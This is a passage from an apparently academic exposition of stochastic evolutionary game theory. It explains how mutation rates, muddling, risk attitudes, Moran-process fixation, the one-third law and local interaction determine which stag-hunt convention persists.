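The same count works for any of the stag hunts in the payoff table. In the main game, if z people in a group of ten hunt stag and everyone meets each of the others once, a stag hunter earns 4(z − 1) and a hare hunter earns 3z + 2(9 − z), which is z + 18. With seven stag hunters, a stag hunter earns 24 and a hare hunter earns 25. With eight, they earn 28 and 26. It therefore takes eight simultaneous mutations to move a group of hare hunters to the stag convention, but only three to move a group of stag hunters to the hare convention.

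The table shows the counts for the three stag hunts. It also shows the waiting times and shares of time those counts imply when each person mutates with probability 0.1 per period and everyone adjusts before the next round of mutations.

| Stag hunt | Mutations to reach stag | Mutations to leave stag | Average wait to leave hare | Average wait to leave stag | Time spent at stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
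| R = 4 | 8 | 3 | 2.7 million periods | 14 periods | 0.0005% |
| R = 6 | 5 | 6 | 610 periods | 6,800 periods | 92% |
| R = 8 | 4 | 7 | 78 periods | 110,000 periods | 99.9% |

With R = 4 the group hunts hare almost all the time, although everyone would be twice as well off hunting stag. With R = 8 the counts are the same as for the students' computers, and the group almost always hunts stag. R = 6 is closer, since the two counts differ by one.

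In a large group, a share of players equal to the threshold x* must mutate to establish stag, and a share 1 − x* must mutate to undo it. Stag therefore lasts when x* is below one half, that is, when stag is risk-dominant.

In a small group, the risk-dominant convention is not always the one that lasts, because nobody hunts with himself. A stag hunter therefore has one fewer stag hunter to meet than a hare hunter has. Suppose R is 5.2, which puts x* at 0.48 and makes stag risk-dominant. A group of ten would still need six mutations to reach stag and only five to leave it, so they would mostly hunt hare. A group of a hundred would need 49 mutations to reach stag and 52 to leave it, so they would mostly hunt stag.

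In Mailath and colleagues' model, the speed at which people adjust doesn't affect which convention lasts. The model requires only that the action with the higher payoff gains users.

When there are more than two conventions, we find, for each one, the combination of paths leading to it from all the others that takes the fewest mistakes in total. The convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable. The number of possible paths grows so quickly with the number of conventions that the calculation soon becomes very complicated.

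### Three theorems for three kinds of game

Mailath and colleagues proved a result for each kind of two-action game, and these results reflect the differences between the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

| Kind of game | Where the group spends its time as mutation becomes rare | Ten people with the payoffs used here |
|---|---|---|
| One action always pays more | Everyone uses that action | All ten defect in the prisoner's dilemma |
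| Two conventions | The risk-dominant convention, if the population is large | Hare with R = 4, stag with R = 6 or 8 |
| Each person prefers what most others are not doing | A mixture, if people adjust slowly | Two or three cooperate in the snowdrift game |

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutation can create cooperators, even ten at once, but there is no threshold above which cooperating becomes the better choice. The group therefore returns to defection after every disturbance, and rarer mutation only makes disturbances less frequent.

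A corollary of the theorem is that when a game has two conventions and both actions have the same worst outcome, the convention with the higher payoff for everyone is also the risk-dominant one. This applies to the students' computers, because a student whose computer matches nobody else's earns nothing with either kind. The better computer therefore carries no extra risk, whereas hunting stag does, which is why the better convention can lose in a stag hunt.

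The condition about speed is necessary in the snowdrift game. In a group of ten, cooperating has a slightly higher payoff than defecting when there are two cooperators, and a slightly lower one when there are three. If only one person reconsiders at a time, the group moves back and forth between two and three cooperators. If everybody reconsiders at once when there are two cooperators, all ten cooperate, then all ten defect, and the group keeps alternating between full cooperation and full defection.

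Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, found a second complication for games of this kind. In their model people copy others, so an action that has died out can return only through mutation. In a group of fixed size, one of the two actions eventually disappears by chance. If mutation is extremely rare, the group then spends nearly all its time with everyone taking the same action, although each person would gain by switching to the other. In a large population such accidents practically never happen, and the mixture of actions persists. Binmore and Samuelson considered the large-population result more useful.

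### How long the long run is

If each of ten students with the worse computer mutates with probability 0.1 per period, it takes 78 periods on average for four of them to change together. For a dormitory of forty, Mailath and colleagues put the wait at about 54,000 periods. The share of students who have to change is almost the same, but fourteen of forty change together far less often than four of ten. The same calculation gives about 14 billion periods for a group of a hundred.

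If a period is a week, forty students would keep the worse computer for a thousand years. It is still true that they will spend nearly all their time with the better one in the long run, but that theorem doesn't help predict what a real dormitory of that size will do. The starting point matters more there than risk dominance.

The prediction becomes precise only as mutation becomes rare, but rarer mutation also lengthens the wait for the population to reach the predicted convention. In the stag hunt with R = 6, cutting the mutation rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the long-run share of time spent at stag from 92% to 99%, but it lengthens the average wait to leave the hare convention from 610 periods to about 41 million.

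Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four lengths of time for this reason. In the short run, a population hardly moves from where it began. In the medium run it responds to selection, and in the long run it reaches a convention that depends on its starting point. In the ultralong run, random shocks move it between conventions often enough that the starting point no longer matters. Stochastic stability describes this last stage, which can arrive much sooner when people deal mostly with a few neighbours.

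### Muddling from one convention to the other

The waits are so long because, apart from mutations, players in these models always choose the strategy with the higher payoff. A hare hunter who reconsiders will therefore keep hunting hare until eight people have mutated to stag. Binmore and Samuelson replaced these perfect maximisers with "muddlers", whose learning is unreliable.

At random moments, a muddler compares their recent earnings, which depend partly on luck, with a fixed aspiration level. If the earnings fall short, the muddler gives up the current action and copies someone picked at random. Very occasionally the copying goes wrong, and this is the only mutation in the model. Once a mutation has produced one stag hunter among the hare hunters, others can copy that person by chance, and enough of this copying can carry the group past its threshold without further mutation.

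This shortens the wait enormously. In their example, a group of 100 people has a mutation rate of 0.001, and the risk-dominant action becomes the better choice once 33 others use it. The group takes about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods to leave the other convention in the model of Mailath and colleagues, but only about 300,000 if its members are muddlers. When mutation is already rare, halving its rate roughly doubles the muddlers' wait but multiplies the wait in the Mailath model by more than eight billion.

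Muddling can also change which convention wins. When many people mutate at once, the group jumps over the whole range of shares in which selection would pull it back, so only the width of that range matters. When people muddle, the group crosses that range one step at a time against the pull, so the strength of the pull matters too.

For example, suppose that stag pays 4.5 instead of 4 in the main game and that a person who reconsiders gives up their action with probability (4.6 − payoff)/10. A stag hunter then gives up stag 1% of the time among stag hunters and 46% of the time among hare hunters. A hare hunter gives up hare 16% of the time among stag hunters and 26% of the time among other hare hunters. Hare is still risk-dominant, since it earns an average of 2.5 against an opponent equally likely to hunt stag or hare, while stag earns 2.25.

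For each action, Binmore and Samuelson's criterion for large populations takes the logarithm of the chance of giving it up and averages this over all possible shares of stag hunters. The action with the lower average lasts. Here stag lasts, with an average of −1.69 against −1.57 for hare, because contented stag hunters almost never try anything else. With the original payoff of 4 and the same rule, stag's average is −1.47 and hare lasts. Stag therefore needs a somewhat higher payoff than in the main game, but it can last without the payoff above 5 that would make it risk-dominant.

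Binmore and Samuelson proved that the higher-payoff convention always wins in their model if it is also risk-dominant, and sometimes wins even if it is not. They then let learning rules compete with one another. Under certain conditions, the rules that no other rule could displace led to the risk-dominant convention, so even in their own analysis muddling does not always overturn the earlier result.

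### When people experiment more in some situations than in others

In all of these models, a person has the same chance of mutating regardless of the group's state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that which convention lasts depends heavily on this assumption. If mutations represent experiments, as economists often suggest, people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to try something new, while people at a worse convention have more.

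In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. The first action earns more only when over three-fifths of the group chooses it, so the second action is risk-dominant, and with equal mutation rates the population spends nearly all its time earning 6. The example then makes mutation rates unequal. People mutate at rate ε when less than three-fifths of the group chooses the first action, and at the lower rate εᵅ, with α above 1, when more than three-fifths does.

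In a group of N people, ending the convention that pays 6 takes about 0.6N mutations and has a probability of the order of ε to the power 0.6N. Ending the convention that pays 8 takes about 0.4N mutations and has a probability of the order of ε to the power 0.4αN. If α is greater than 3/2, the second exponent is larger, so the better convention outlasts the risk-dominant one even though fewer mutations can end it, because each of those mutations is much rarer.

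Stag needs a stronger effect to win in the main ten-person stag hunt, because leaving hare takes eight mutations and leaving stag takes three. It wins if α is above 8/3. With α = 3 and ε = 0.1, one hare hunter in ten and one stag hunter in a thousand mutate each period, and the group hunts stag about 76% of the time.

For stag to win, the ratio between the two mutation rates has to grow as mutation becomes rarer. If stag hunters always mutate at a tenth of the rate of hare hunters, the powers of ε are still 3 and 8, and hare wins in the limit. Someone who thinks mutation rates shrink in proportion everywhere can therefore regard the risk-dominance result as quite robust.

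Bergin and Lipman's theorem generalises this example to any process of adjustment and any account of how mutations affect it. For any long-run behaviour that is possible without mutation, including any division of time between all stag and all hare, some set of small mutation rates produces long-run behaviour arbitrarily close to it. Mutation therefore narrows down the possible outcomes only through a theorist's assumptions about how its rate varies.

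Bergin and Lipman did not argue for any particular pattern of mutation rates. One can argue that mutation is pure noise and should be equally common in every state, or that mistakes that lose more payoff should become rare faster than those that lose less. The economist Lawrence Blume had considered a third possibility, in which people experiment less in a state the more often the group has been there. The convention that comes first may then last simply because people stop testing it. Bergin and Lipman concluded that theorists cannot choose between such assumptions without a model of what mutations are and why people make them, and later researchers have tried to supply one.

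### Mistakes that depend on how well people are doing

In *The evolution of conventions under condition-dependent mistakes* (2019), Bilancini and Boncinelli assumed that people who have just earned more make fewer mistakes. They borrowed the idea from biology, where organisms in poor condition have higher mutation rates. A well-fed hunter may make fewer mistakes, and a hunter who is doing well has less reason to experiment.

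They also let hunting partners stay together. After each hunt, a partnership breaks up with a fixed probability, and people without a partner pair up at random. Their main results assume that a hare hunter earns at least as much with another hare hunter as with a stag hunter. Skyrms's original version, in which a hare is always worth 3 and a share of a stag 4, meets this condition, but the main stag hunt doesn't, because its hare hunters compete. For large populations playing Skyrms's version, their results give the following conventions.

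| What mistakes depend on | Break-up chance up to 1/4 | Between 1/4 and 3/4 | Above 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all are equally likely | Both last | Hare | Hare |
| The loss the mistake would cause | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| The payoff just earned | Stag | Hare | Hare |

The left-hand column differs from the rest because a single mistake can end either convention when partners rarely change. Suppose a hare hunter's partner hunts stag by mistake. If there is at least a three-quarters chance that they will hunt together again, switching to stag earns the hare hunter an average of 3 or more, at least as much as hare. Stag can then spread as partners change. A single mistaken hare hunter can end the stag convention in the same way. If all mistakes are equally likely, neither convention has an advantage. If people make fewer mistakes after earning more, the mistake that ends the stag convention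 is rarer, because the person who would have to make it has just earned 4 rather than 3.

When hunters change partners often, this kind of mistake can work against stag. In Skyrms's version, raising the value of a stag share to 8 makes stag risk-dominant, and with a new partner for every hunt, stag lasts if mistakes are equally likely. But a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare by mistake gets nothing and is then especially likely to make a mistake too, while a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag by mistake still gets a hare. Mistakes therefore spread more easily among stag hunters, and if the mistake rate is sensitive enough to the last payoff, hare takes over in the long run.

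Bilancini and Boncinelli trace this to bad luck in finding partners. If everybody instead meets everybody else in each period, that bad luck disappears, and stag may last even where hare is risk-dominant, provided that stag's threshold is not too high. The same assumption about mistakes therefore makes stag more or less likely to last, depending on how people meet. Bilancini and Boncinelli noted that no experiment had yet directly tested whether people err in this way.

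### Attitudes to risk

The calculations so far treat an even chance of 4 or nothing as worth exactly 2. This is correct if the payoffs measure how much a person values each outcome. If the payoffs are amounts of meat or money, people who dislike risk will value the gamble at less than 2, and people who enjoy risk will value it at more.

Nax and Newton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run*, worked out when risk attitudes leave the winning convention unchanged. If people are risk-averse, meaning they value each additional unit of payoff less than the one before, a risk-dominant action stays risk-dominant however risk-averse they are, provided it is also the maximin action, the one with the better worst case. If people are risk-seeking, it stays risk-dominant provided it is also payoff-dominant. If the relevant condition fails, some degree of risk aversion or risk seeking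 makes the other action risk-dominant.

Hare is the maximin action in every stag hunt, because hunting stag alone is the worst outcome. In the main game hare is also risk-dominant, and it stays so however risk-averse people are. But if people like risk enough to value an outcome at the square of its payoff, stag's two outcomes add up to 16 and hare's to 13, so stag becomes risk-dominant. With R = 8, stag is risk-dominant when people are risk-neutral, but risk aversion can reverse this. If people value an outcome at the square root of its payoff, stag's two outcomes add up to 2.83 and hare's to 3.15, so a fairly ordinary dislike of risk is enough to make hare last.

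Nax and Newton also explained an earlier finding by Ryoji Sawa and Jiabin Wu, who had linked the maximin condition to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Sawa and Wu's theorem assumed that people were both risk-averse and loss-averse, and Nax and Newton showed that risk aversion alone produces the result.

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, put attitudes to risk on a single scale and found the point at which the long-run winner changes. They value a gamble at (1/β) ln(E[e^(β × payoff)]), where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. When β is zero this is the ordinary average. When β is positive it gives extra weight to good outcomes, and when β is negative to bad ones. The threshold becomes

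x* = (e^(βP) − e^(βS)) / ((e^(βR) − e^(βT)) + (e^(βP) − e^(βS)))

which is the earlier formula with each payoff replaced by its exponential. As β rises, the threshold of a stag hunt falls continuously from 1 towards 0, so it passes one half exactly once. Every stag hunt therefore has a cutoff value of β, below which hare lasts and above which stag lasts, at least in large populations.

In the main stag hunt the cutoff is about 0.28. People with that value of β would be indifferent between a certain 2.54 and an even chance of 4 or nothing. The cutoff is about −0.12 for R = 6 and about −0.21 for R = 8. At the R = 8 cutoff, people would value an even chance of 8 or nothing at only a certain 2.47, so a population has to be quite averse to risk before it abandons a stag worth 8.

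These cutoffs assume that all mistakes are equally likely. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that there is also a single cutoff under logit choice, where mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, but it may be different. In the main stag hunt, their formula puts it at about 0.42. A population with β between 0.28 and 0.42 would therefore settle on stag if all mistakes were equally likely, but on hare under logit choice.

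### Mixing different ways of choosing

Real groups presumably contain people who decide in different ways. In *Building Stable Conventions*, Newton (2018) showed that this need not matter. He calls a rule for choosing asymmetric towards a convention if it makes switches to that convention at least as likely as the opposite switches in mirror-image circumstances. For example, if a rule is asymmetric towards stag, a person who follows it must be at least as likely to switch from hare to stag when seven of the others hunt stag as from stag to hare when seven hunt hare. The condition covers all such comparisons, including those in which even more of the others already follow the favoured convention.

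If everyone's rule is asymmetric towards the same convention, that convention is stochastically stable. This holds even if one person uses different rules on different days, and whether people revise their choices together or separately. Newton's proof covers people who choose the best reply with occasional mistakes, people who imitate, and small coalitions that change together, provided each rule meets the asymmetry condition. A theorist can therefore check each rule separately, without working out how the whole population moves between conventions.

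The theorem gives no answer when the rules lean in different directions, which can easily happen in the main stag hunt. A self-interested person who makes random mistakes leans towards hare, because hare is risk-dominant. Newton also considers people who try to maximise someone else's payoff. In the main game they always hunt stag, because this gives a stag-hunting partner 4 instead of 0 and a hare-hunting partner 3 instead of 2. In a group with both kinds of people, the convention that lasts depends on how many there are of each and how often they make mistakes.

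## Small populations, where a single newcomer can take over

In a group of ten hare hunters who nearly always switch to the action with the higher payoff, eight must mutate at once for the group to reach the stag convention. Binmore and Samuelson's muddlers need only one mutation, because they sometimes copy the action with the lower payoff by chance. Biologists have a simpler model in which the lower-payoff action can also spread by chance, because a higher payoff only improves the odds of leaving offspring. This model gives the exact probability that a single stag hunter's action will spread to the whole group.

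### The Moran process

The model is the Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran. It keeps a population at a constant size N and repeats three steps:

1. Everyone plays the game with everyone else, and each individual's average payoff determines their fitness.
2. One individual reproduces. The chance of being that individual is proportional to fitness.
3. The offspring takes the parent's action and replaces a member of the population picked at random.

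In a society, the "offspring" can be someone who gives up their own action and adopts that of a successful person.

In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) set fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. At w = 0, payoffs don't affect fitness and the process is neutral, so reproduction depends only on chance.

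Without mutation, one action eventually takes over the entire population, an event called fixation. Suppose that i members hunt stag, and write fᵢ for a stag hunter's fitness and gᵢ for a hare hunter's. Whenever the number of stag hunters changes, the odds that it rises rather than falls are fᵢ to gᵢ. The probability that one stag hunter's action reaches fixation is

ρ = 1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁g₂)/(f₁f₂) + … + (g₁g₂…g_{N−1})/(f₁f₂…f_{N−1}))

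If payoffs don't matter, every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/N, which is 10% in a group of ten. The table gives the chances for this group size with w = 0.1.

| Stag hunt | Chance that one stag hunter takes over a hare group | Chance that one hare hunter takes over a stag group |
|---|---|---|
| R = 4 | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| R = 6 | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| R = 8 | 8.9% | 4.9% |

In the main game, a lone stag hunter has a fitness of 0.9 and each hare hunter about 1.11, so the first change in the number of stag hunters has a 45% chance of being an increase. That chance rises with each additional stag hunter, and once there are eight, selection favours stag. Most newcomers die out early, but about one in seventeen gets past the threshold by luck and takes over.

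If one offspring in a hundred mutates, a group of ten hare hunters switches to hunting stag after about 174 generations on average, where a generation is ten births. When hunters always adjust towards the better action, the same switch takes 2.7 million periods, even with mutation ten times as common.

As the value of the stag, R, grows without limit, a newcomer's chance of taking over a large population with w = 0.1 rises only toward 45%, because a lone stag hunter still earns nothing until it gains a companion. If fitness depended on payoff alone (w = 1), a lone stag hunter would have zero fitness and could never reproduce.

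### The one-third law

Nowak and colleagues asked when selection helps a newcomer, in the sense of raising its chance above 1/N. For weak selection the answer is simple. When w is small, each product in the formula is approximately 1 minus w times the sum of stag's payoff advantages up to that point. The advantage with one stag hunter appears in every product, and the advantage with N − 1 stag hunters appears only in the last. Adding everything up, selection helps the newcomer if

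(N − 1)Δ₁ + (N − 2)Δ₂ + … + 1·Δ_{N−1} > 0

where Δᵢ is the average payoff of a stag hunter minus that of a hare hunter when i members hunt stag.

The weights reflect how often each state occurs. A neutral population that starts with one stag hunter passes through the state with i stag hunters, on average, a number of times proportional to N − i. Most lineages die out early, so states with few stag hunters occur more often and the payoffs in those states matter more.

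In a large population, the average share under these weights is one-third. Because the payoff advantage g(x) is a straight line, its weighted average is its value at x = 1/3. This gives the one-third law, under which selection helps a stag newcomer if stag is the better action when a third of the population hunts stag, or equivalently if the threshold x* is below one-third.

In the main game g(1/3) is −1, and with R = 6 it is −1/3. With R = 8 it is +1/3, so this is the only one of the three games that passes. The exact condition for a group of size N is

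R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) > T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4)

With R = 8 and N = 10, the two sides are 64 and 65, so even this game narrowly fails the condition. The group needs at least twelve members for the condition to hold.

In the R = 6 game, both conventions resist newcomers because the thresholds for stag (0.4) and hare (0.6) are both above one-third. Stag is nevertheless risk-dominant, and the mutation counts in a group of ten also favour it. A convention can therefore be hard to start and still be the more common one in the long run, if the other is even harder to start.

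Nowak and colleagues concluded that the usual test of evolutionary stability is not enough in a finite population of size N, and proposed that selection must also keep a single mutant's chance of taking over below 1/N. Under weak selection, hare fails this stricter test when R = 8 and the population has at least twelve members.

They developed the law to explain how cooperation starts in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their example has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma above, and an encounter lasts n rounds on average. Some players always defect, and others play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. The game between these two strategies is a stag hunt if n is above 2, and tit-for-tat is risk-dominant if n is above 2.5. Selection helps a single tit-for-tat player in a large population if n is above 3, but in a group of four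 n has to be above 6.75, because helping a competitor is a disadvantage in very small groups.

#### How far the law reaches

"Weak selection in a large population" roughly requires N times w to be small, not just w. Take the R = 8 game in a population of 100. With w = 0.001, a stag newcomer's chance is about 1.01%, barely above the neutral 1%. With w = 0.1, it falls to about 0.2%, because the population is large enough for selection of that strength to eliminate most newcomers before they reach the threshold. For any fixed strength of selection, the chance goes to zero as the population grows. We can therefore use the law to determine whether weak selection favors or opposes a newcomer, but the effect can be very slight.

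*Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) extends the one-third law to a population divided into many large groups, weighting each group's payoffs by how much that group contributes to later generations. The law depends on a constant population size. In simulations of growing populations, *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found that selection can raise a newcomer's chance of taking over even when the threshold is one-third or higher.

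Changing payoffs can also help a newcomer take over. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, studied a population whose game switches at random between a coordination game, such as a stag hunt, and one where the two actions coexist, such as a snowdrift game. At some switching rates, a mutant is more likely to take over than it would be in either game alone. The payoffs used above suggest why. In the snowdrift game, selection favours cooperators until they make up a third of the population. If the game then becomes the stag hunt with R = 8, whose threshold is lower, at 2/7, selection continues to favour them until everyone cooperates.

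### Which action is more common in the long run

If mutation is rare, a population is nearly always uniform, and it switches convention whenever a newcomer takes over, so the time it spends at stag and at hare is proportional to the chances that a stag newcomer and a hare newcomer take over. By the fixation formula, hare's chance divided by stag's is the product of the ratios g₁/f₁ to g_{N−1}/f_{N−1}. Each state counts once in this product, so all states have equal weight and the average share of stag hunters is one-half. In a large population under weak selection, stag is therefore more common if it is the better action when half the population hunts stag, which is the definition of risk dominance.

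Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved a much more general version. Write a, b, c and d for R, S, T and P. For a wide class of processes, stag is more common than hare, averaged over time, exactly when

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2)

This inequality holds for any mutation rate, strength of selection and population size, and it also holds in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Mailath and colleagues had found the same inequality by counting mutations.

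In their main example, a randomly chosen person compares payoffs with another random person and copies that person with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(own payoff − other's payoff))), where β is the strength of selection. Sometimes the person mutates instead, switching to a random action. The table shows the condition applied to a group of ten, along with the time the group spends at stag under this rule when mutation is rare.

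| Stag hunt | Left side | Right side | Time at stag, β = 0.1 | Time at stag, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 4 | 32 | 46 | 33% | 0.09% |
| R = 6 | 48 | 46 | 52% | 73% |
| R = 8 | 64 | 46 | 71% | 99.99% |

Stronger selection doesn't change which action is more common, but it makes the difference much larger. It also makes both kinds of takeover very unlikely, so the group may keep its first convention for a very long time before these averages describe its behavior.

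The proof relies on a symmetry between the two actions. If the two sides of the inequality are equal, stag's advantage with j stag hunters equals hare's advantage with j hare hunters. The population therefore spends as much time with j stag hunters as with j hare hunters, whatever the mutation rate. Raising a or b increases the time spent hunting stag, and raising c or d increases the time spent hunting hare.

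Dividing the inequality by N gives a(1 − 2/N) + b > c + d(1 − 2/N). In a large population this becomes a + b > c + d, which is risk dominance. The 2/N correction arises because nobody hunts with himself, and it disappears if the model allows that. The correction matters in small groups. With R = 6, stag is more common in groups of more than eight and hare in groups of fewer than eight. With R = 8, the dividing line is four. In the main game, hare is more common at every size.

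Antal and colleagues require that payoffs from different encounters add up and that competition between the two actions depend only on the difference in their payoffs. The ordinary Moran process breaks the second requirement unless selection is weak, because it depends on the ratio of two fitnesses, and a given gap makes a bigger ratio when both payoffs are low. Payoffs are lowest when few people hunt stag, which is also when hare has the advantage. This is why, in the earlier table for w = 0.1, a hare newcomer does slightly better than a stag newcomer with R = 6 (7.4% against 7.3%), although the condition favours stag by 48 to 46. With w = 0.01 stag is ahead, as the condition predicts. Binmore and Samuelson's muddlers also break the second requirement, because they compare their payoff with a fixed aspiration instead of someone else's payoff, so they can settle on a convention that isn't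 risk-dominant.

### How long a takeover takes

The probability of a takeover says nothing about its speed. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculated how long a single newcomer needs to take over, counting only the attempts that succeed. In a neutral Moran population the average is N(N − 1) births, or N − 1 generations. With selection, it depends on the kind of game:

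- In stag hunts and other coordination games, and in games such as the prisoner's dilemma where one action always pays more, the time grows in proportion to N ln N births, or ln N generations. Doubling a population from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only about 10% to the number of generations.
- In the snowdrift game, the time grows exponentially with N, because selection keeps returning the population to its mixture. With the snowdrift payoffs used above and w = 0.1, their formula implies that the time increases roughly tenfold for every 136 people added.

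*Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) finds a similar split within the snowdrift game when players can use many strategies. The time until one of two competing strategies takes over grows exponentially with population size if they lie on opposite sides of the equilibrium, but only linearly if they lie on the same side.

Antal and Scheuring also proved that in any given game, a successful takeover takes the same average time for both actions. In the main stag hunt with w = 0.1, a hare newcomer is twice as likely to succeed as a stag newcomer, but when either succeeds, it takes equally long on average. In their proof, reversing any sequence of changes that leads from one stag hunter to all stag gives a sequence that leads from one hare hunter to all hare. The two sequences have the same number of steps, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every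 such pair, so the average times are equal.

In a large population where chance plays no role, a stag convention spreads slowly just above its threshold and never spreads below it. In a small group, chance can carry a stag lineage through the region below the threshold. The lineages that get through do so quickly, because those that linger there usually die out. They take about as long as hare would take to cross the same region in the other direction with selection favoring it. Someone who saw only these successful cases would see a fast rise and no sign that selection had opposed the first two-thirds of it. A quick start is therefore not evidence against a stag hunt if the group is small.

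Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, found that the change in the time a successful takeover takes under weak selection depends only on the population size and on a − b − c + d, the slope of g(x), not on the threshold. The slope is 3 in the main stag hunt, 7 with R = 8, −3 in the snowdrift game and −1 in the prisoner's dilemma. In a population of 100 using the copying rule with β = 0.005, successful takeovers are about 4% faster than neutral in the main stag hunt, 10% faster with R = 8, and about 4% slower in the snowdrift game.

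In the prisoner's dilemma, takeovers by a defector are about 1% slower, even though selection favours the defector at every step. A likely reason is that the defector's advantage is greatest at the start, when it saves lineages that would otherwise have died out, and these slow starters raise the average time. Altrock and Traulsen note that the effect disappears when selection is stronger.

The positive slope that makes a stag convention accelerate in a large population thus also makes a lucky takeover quick in a small one. Antal and Scheuring checked about 50,000 random payoff tables for every population size from 2 to 100 and never found a coordination game in which fixation took longer than in the neutral case. They conjectured that none exists but did not prove it.

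### Rare and frequent mutation

The reasoning about time spent at stag and hare assumed that each newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. This is called the rare-mutation approximation. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), it reduces a population's history to a list of the strategies that held the population in turn and the number of newcomers each one resisted.

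*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) uses a theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof, which shows that when mutation is rare enough, the long-run distribution over all the states is approximately the distribution over the uniform ones, where everyone takes the same action. This greatly reduces the number of states to analyze when there are more than two actions. A population of 100 with three actions has 5,151 states, but only three are uniform, and that number does not grow with the population.

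The rare-mutation approximation requires lower mutation rates in larger populations. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) cites a limit of 1/(N ln N), which is about 4% for ten people and 0.2% for a hundred. Antal and colleagues use a stricter limit, well below 1/N². Neither limit is low enough for a large population in a snowdrift game, where a takeover can last longer than any realistic interval between mutations. Antal and colleagues point out that people try new things fairly often, so the approximation may suit genes better than customs.

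When mutation is more frequent, the population stops being uniform. In *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) found that the dividing line for a neutral population with two actions is a mutation rate of 1/(N + 2). Below this rate, the population spends most of its time near one of the two uniform states, while above it the most common state is an even split. At this rate, every share is about equally common, and the sum of squared shares averages 2/3.

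Payoffs make no difference in a neutral population, so nearly everyone in a small group may act alike for long periods even though nobody gains from matching the others. Uniform behaviour is therefore even weaker evidence of a convention in a small group than in a large one.

With selection, the same change happens around a different point. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma with w = 0.2 at a mutation rate below the critical value for 50 people and above it for 10,000. The population of 50 was most often all defectors, with a second, smaller peak at all cooperators. The population of 10,000 stayed around 14% cooperators, where the sum of squared shares is 0.76. The larger population was usually less uniform, but its long-run distribution had one peak instead of two.

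By the condition of Antal and colleagues, frequent mutation doesn't change which action is more common in a stag hunt, but it makes the answer less important. As the mutation rate approaches 1, each action's share approaches half of the population. With R = 6 and ten people, stag's payoff advantage at an even split is only 0.11, so stag would be only slightly more common.

### Three competing conventions

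All of these results concern two actions. With three, the population can move in two dimensions and the formula for ρ no longer applies. Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, found a formula for weak selection in a coordination game with three options, where option i has a fitness of 1 + sᵢxᵢ. Here xᵢ is its share of the population and sᵢ its value to people who agree on it. After some rearranging, the chance that option 1 takes over is

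x₁ + (Nx₁/6) × (s₁(1 − x₁²) − s₂x₂(1 + x₂) − s₃x₃(1 + x₃))

The first term is the option's chance of taking over without selection, which equals its current share. The rest is the effect of selection. The formula agreed closely with a million simulated runs for each starting point.

If the three options are equally good, with value s, the formula reduces to x₁ + (Ns/6) × x₁(x₁ − H), where H is the sum of the squared shares. The expression x₁(x₁ − H) is the growth rate of an option under the replicator equation, so selection improves an option's chance exactly when it would be growing in a large population. In the earlier example, where the options start with 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the first always wins in a large population without chance. In a population of 100 with s = 0.006, however, selection is so weak that their chances of taking over, 40.2%, 35.0% and 24.8%, are almost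 the same as their starting shares.

According to the formula, if everyone follows one convention, selection favors a newcomer's alternative only if it is worth more than twice as much, which is the one-third law again. If the population is evenly divided between two conventions of equal value, one and a half times as much is enough, because neither rewards its followers as well as a universal convention would. Braga and colleagues derived the formula only for weak selection, with values of s below about 1/N, and propose studying stronger selection and populations with a network structure next.

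## Computer simulations of neighbours, networks and repeated play

The replicator equation, the mutation counts and the one-third law all assume that each person is equally likely to meet anyone else. Most people deal mainly with neighbours, relatives and colleagues, many of whom they meet repeatedly. Researchers mostly study such populations by computer simulation, but a ring of neighbours is simple enough to work out by hand.

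### A ring of neighbours

Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) compares a large population that mixes at random with one in which people meet only a few neighbours. Under random mixing, history largely determines which convention people follow, because enough simultaneous mutations to change it take so long to occur. When people meet only neighbours, the population can reach the risk-dominant convention quickly.

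Suppose that 100 people sit in a ring and each hunts with the two people next to them. Anyone who reconsiders picks the better action given what those two are doing. In the stag hunt with R = 6, a hare hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour earns an average of 2.5 from hare and would earn 3 from stag, so one such neighbour is enough to make switching worthwhile. A lone stag hunter among hare hunters earns nothing and will go back to hare at the next opportunity. But if people reconsider one at a time in random order, there is a two-thirds chance that one of the two neighbours reconsiders first and switches to stag. Each of the pair then has a stag-hunting neighbour, so both keep hunting stag unless there is further mutation, and everyone else eventually joins them.

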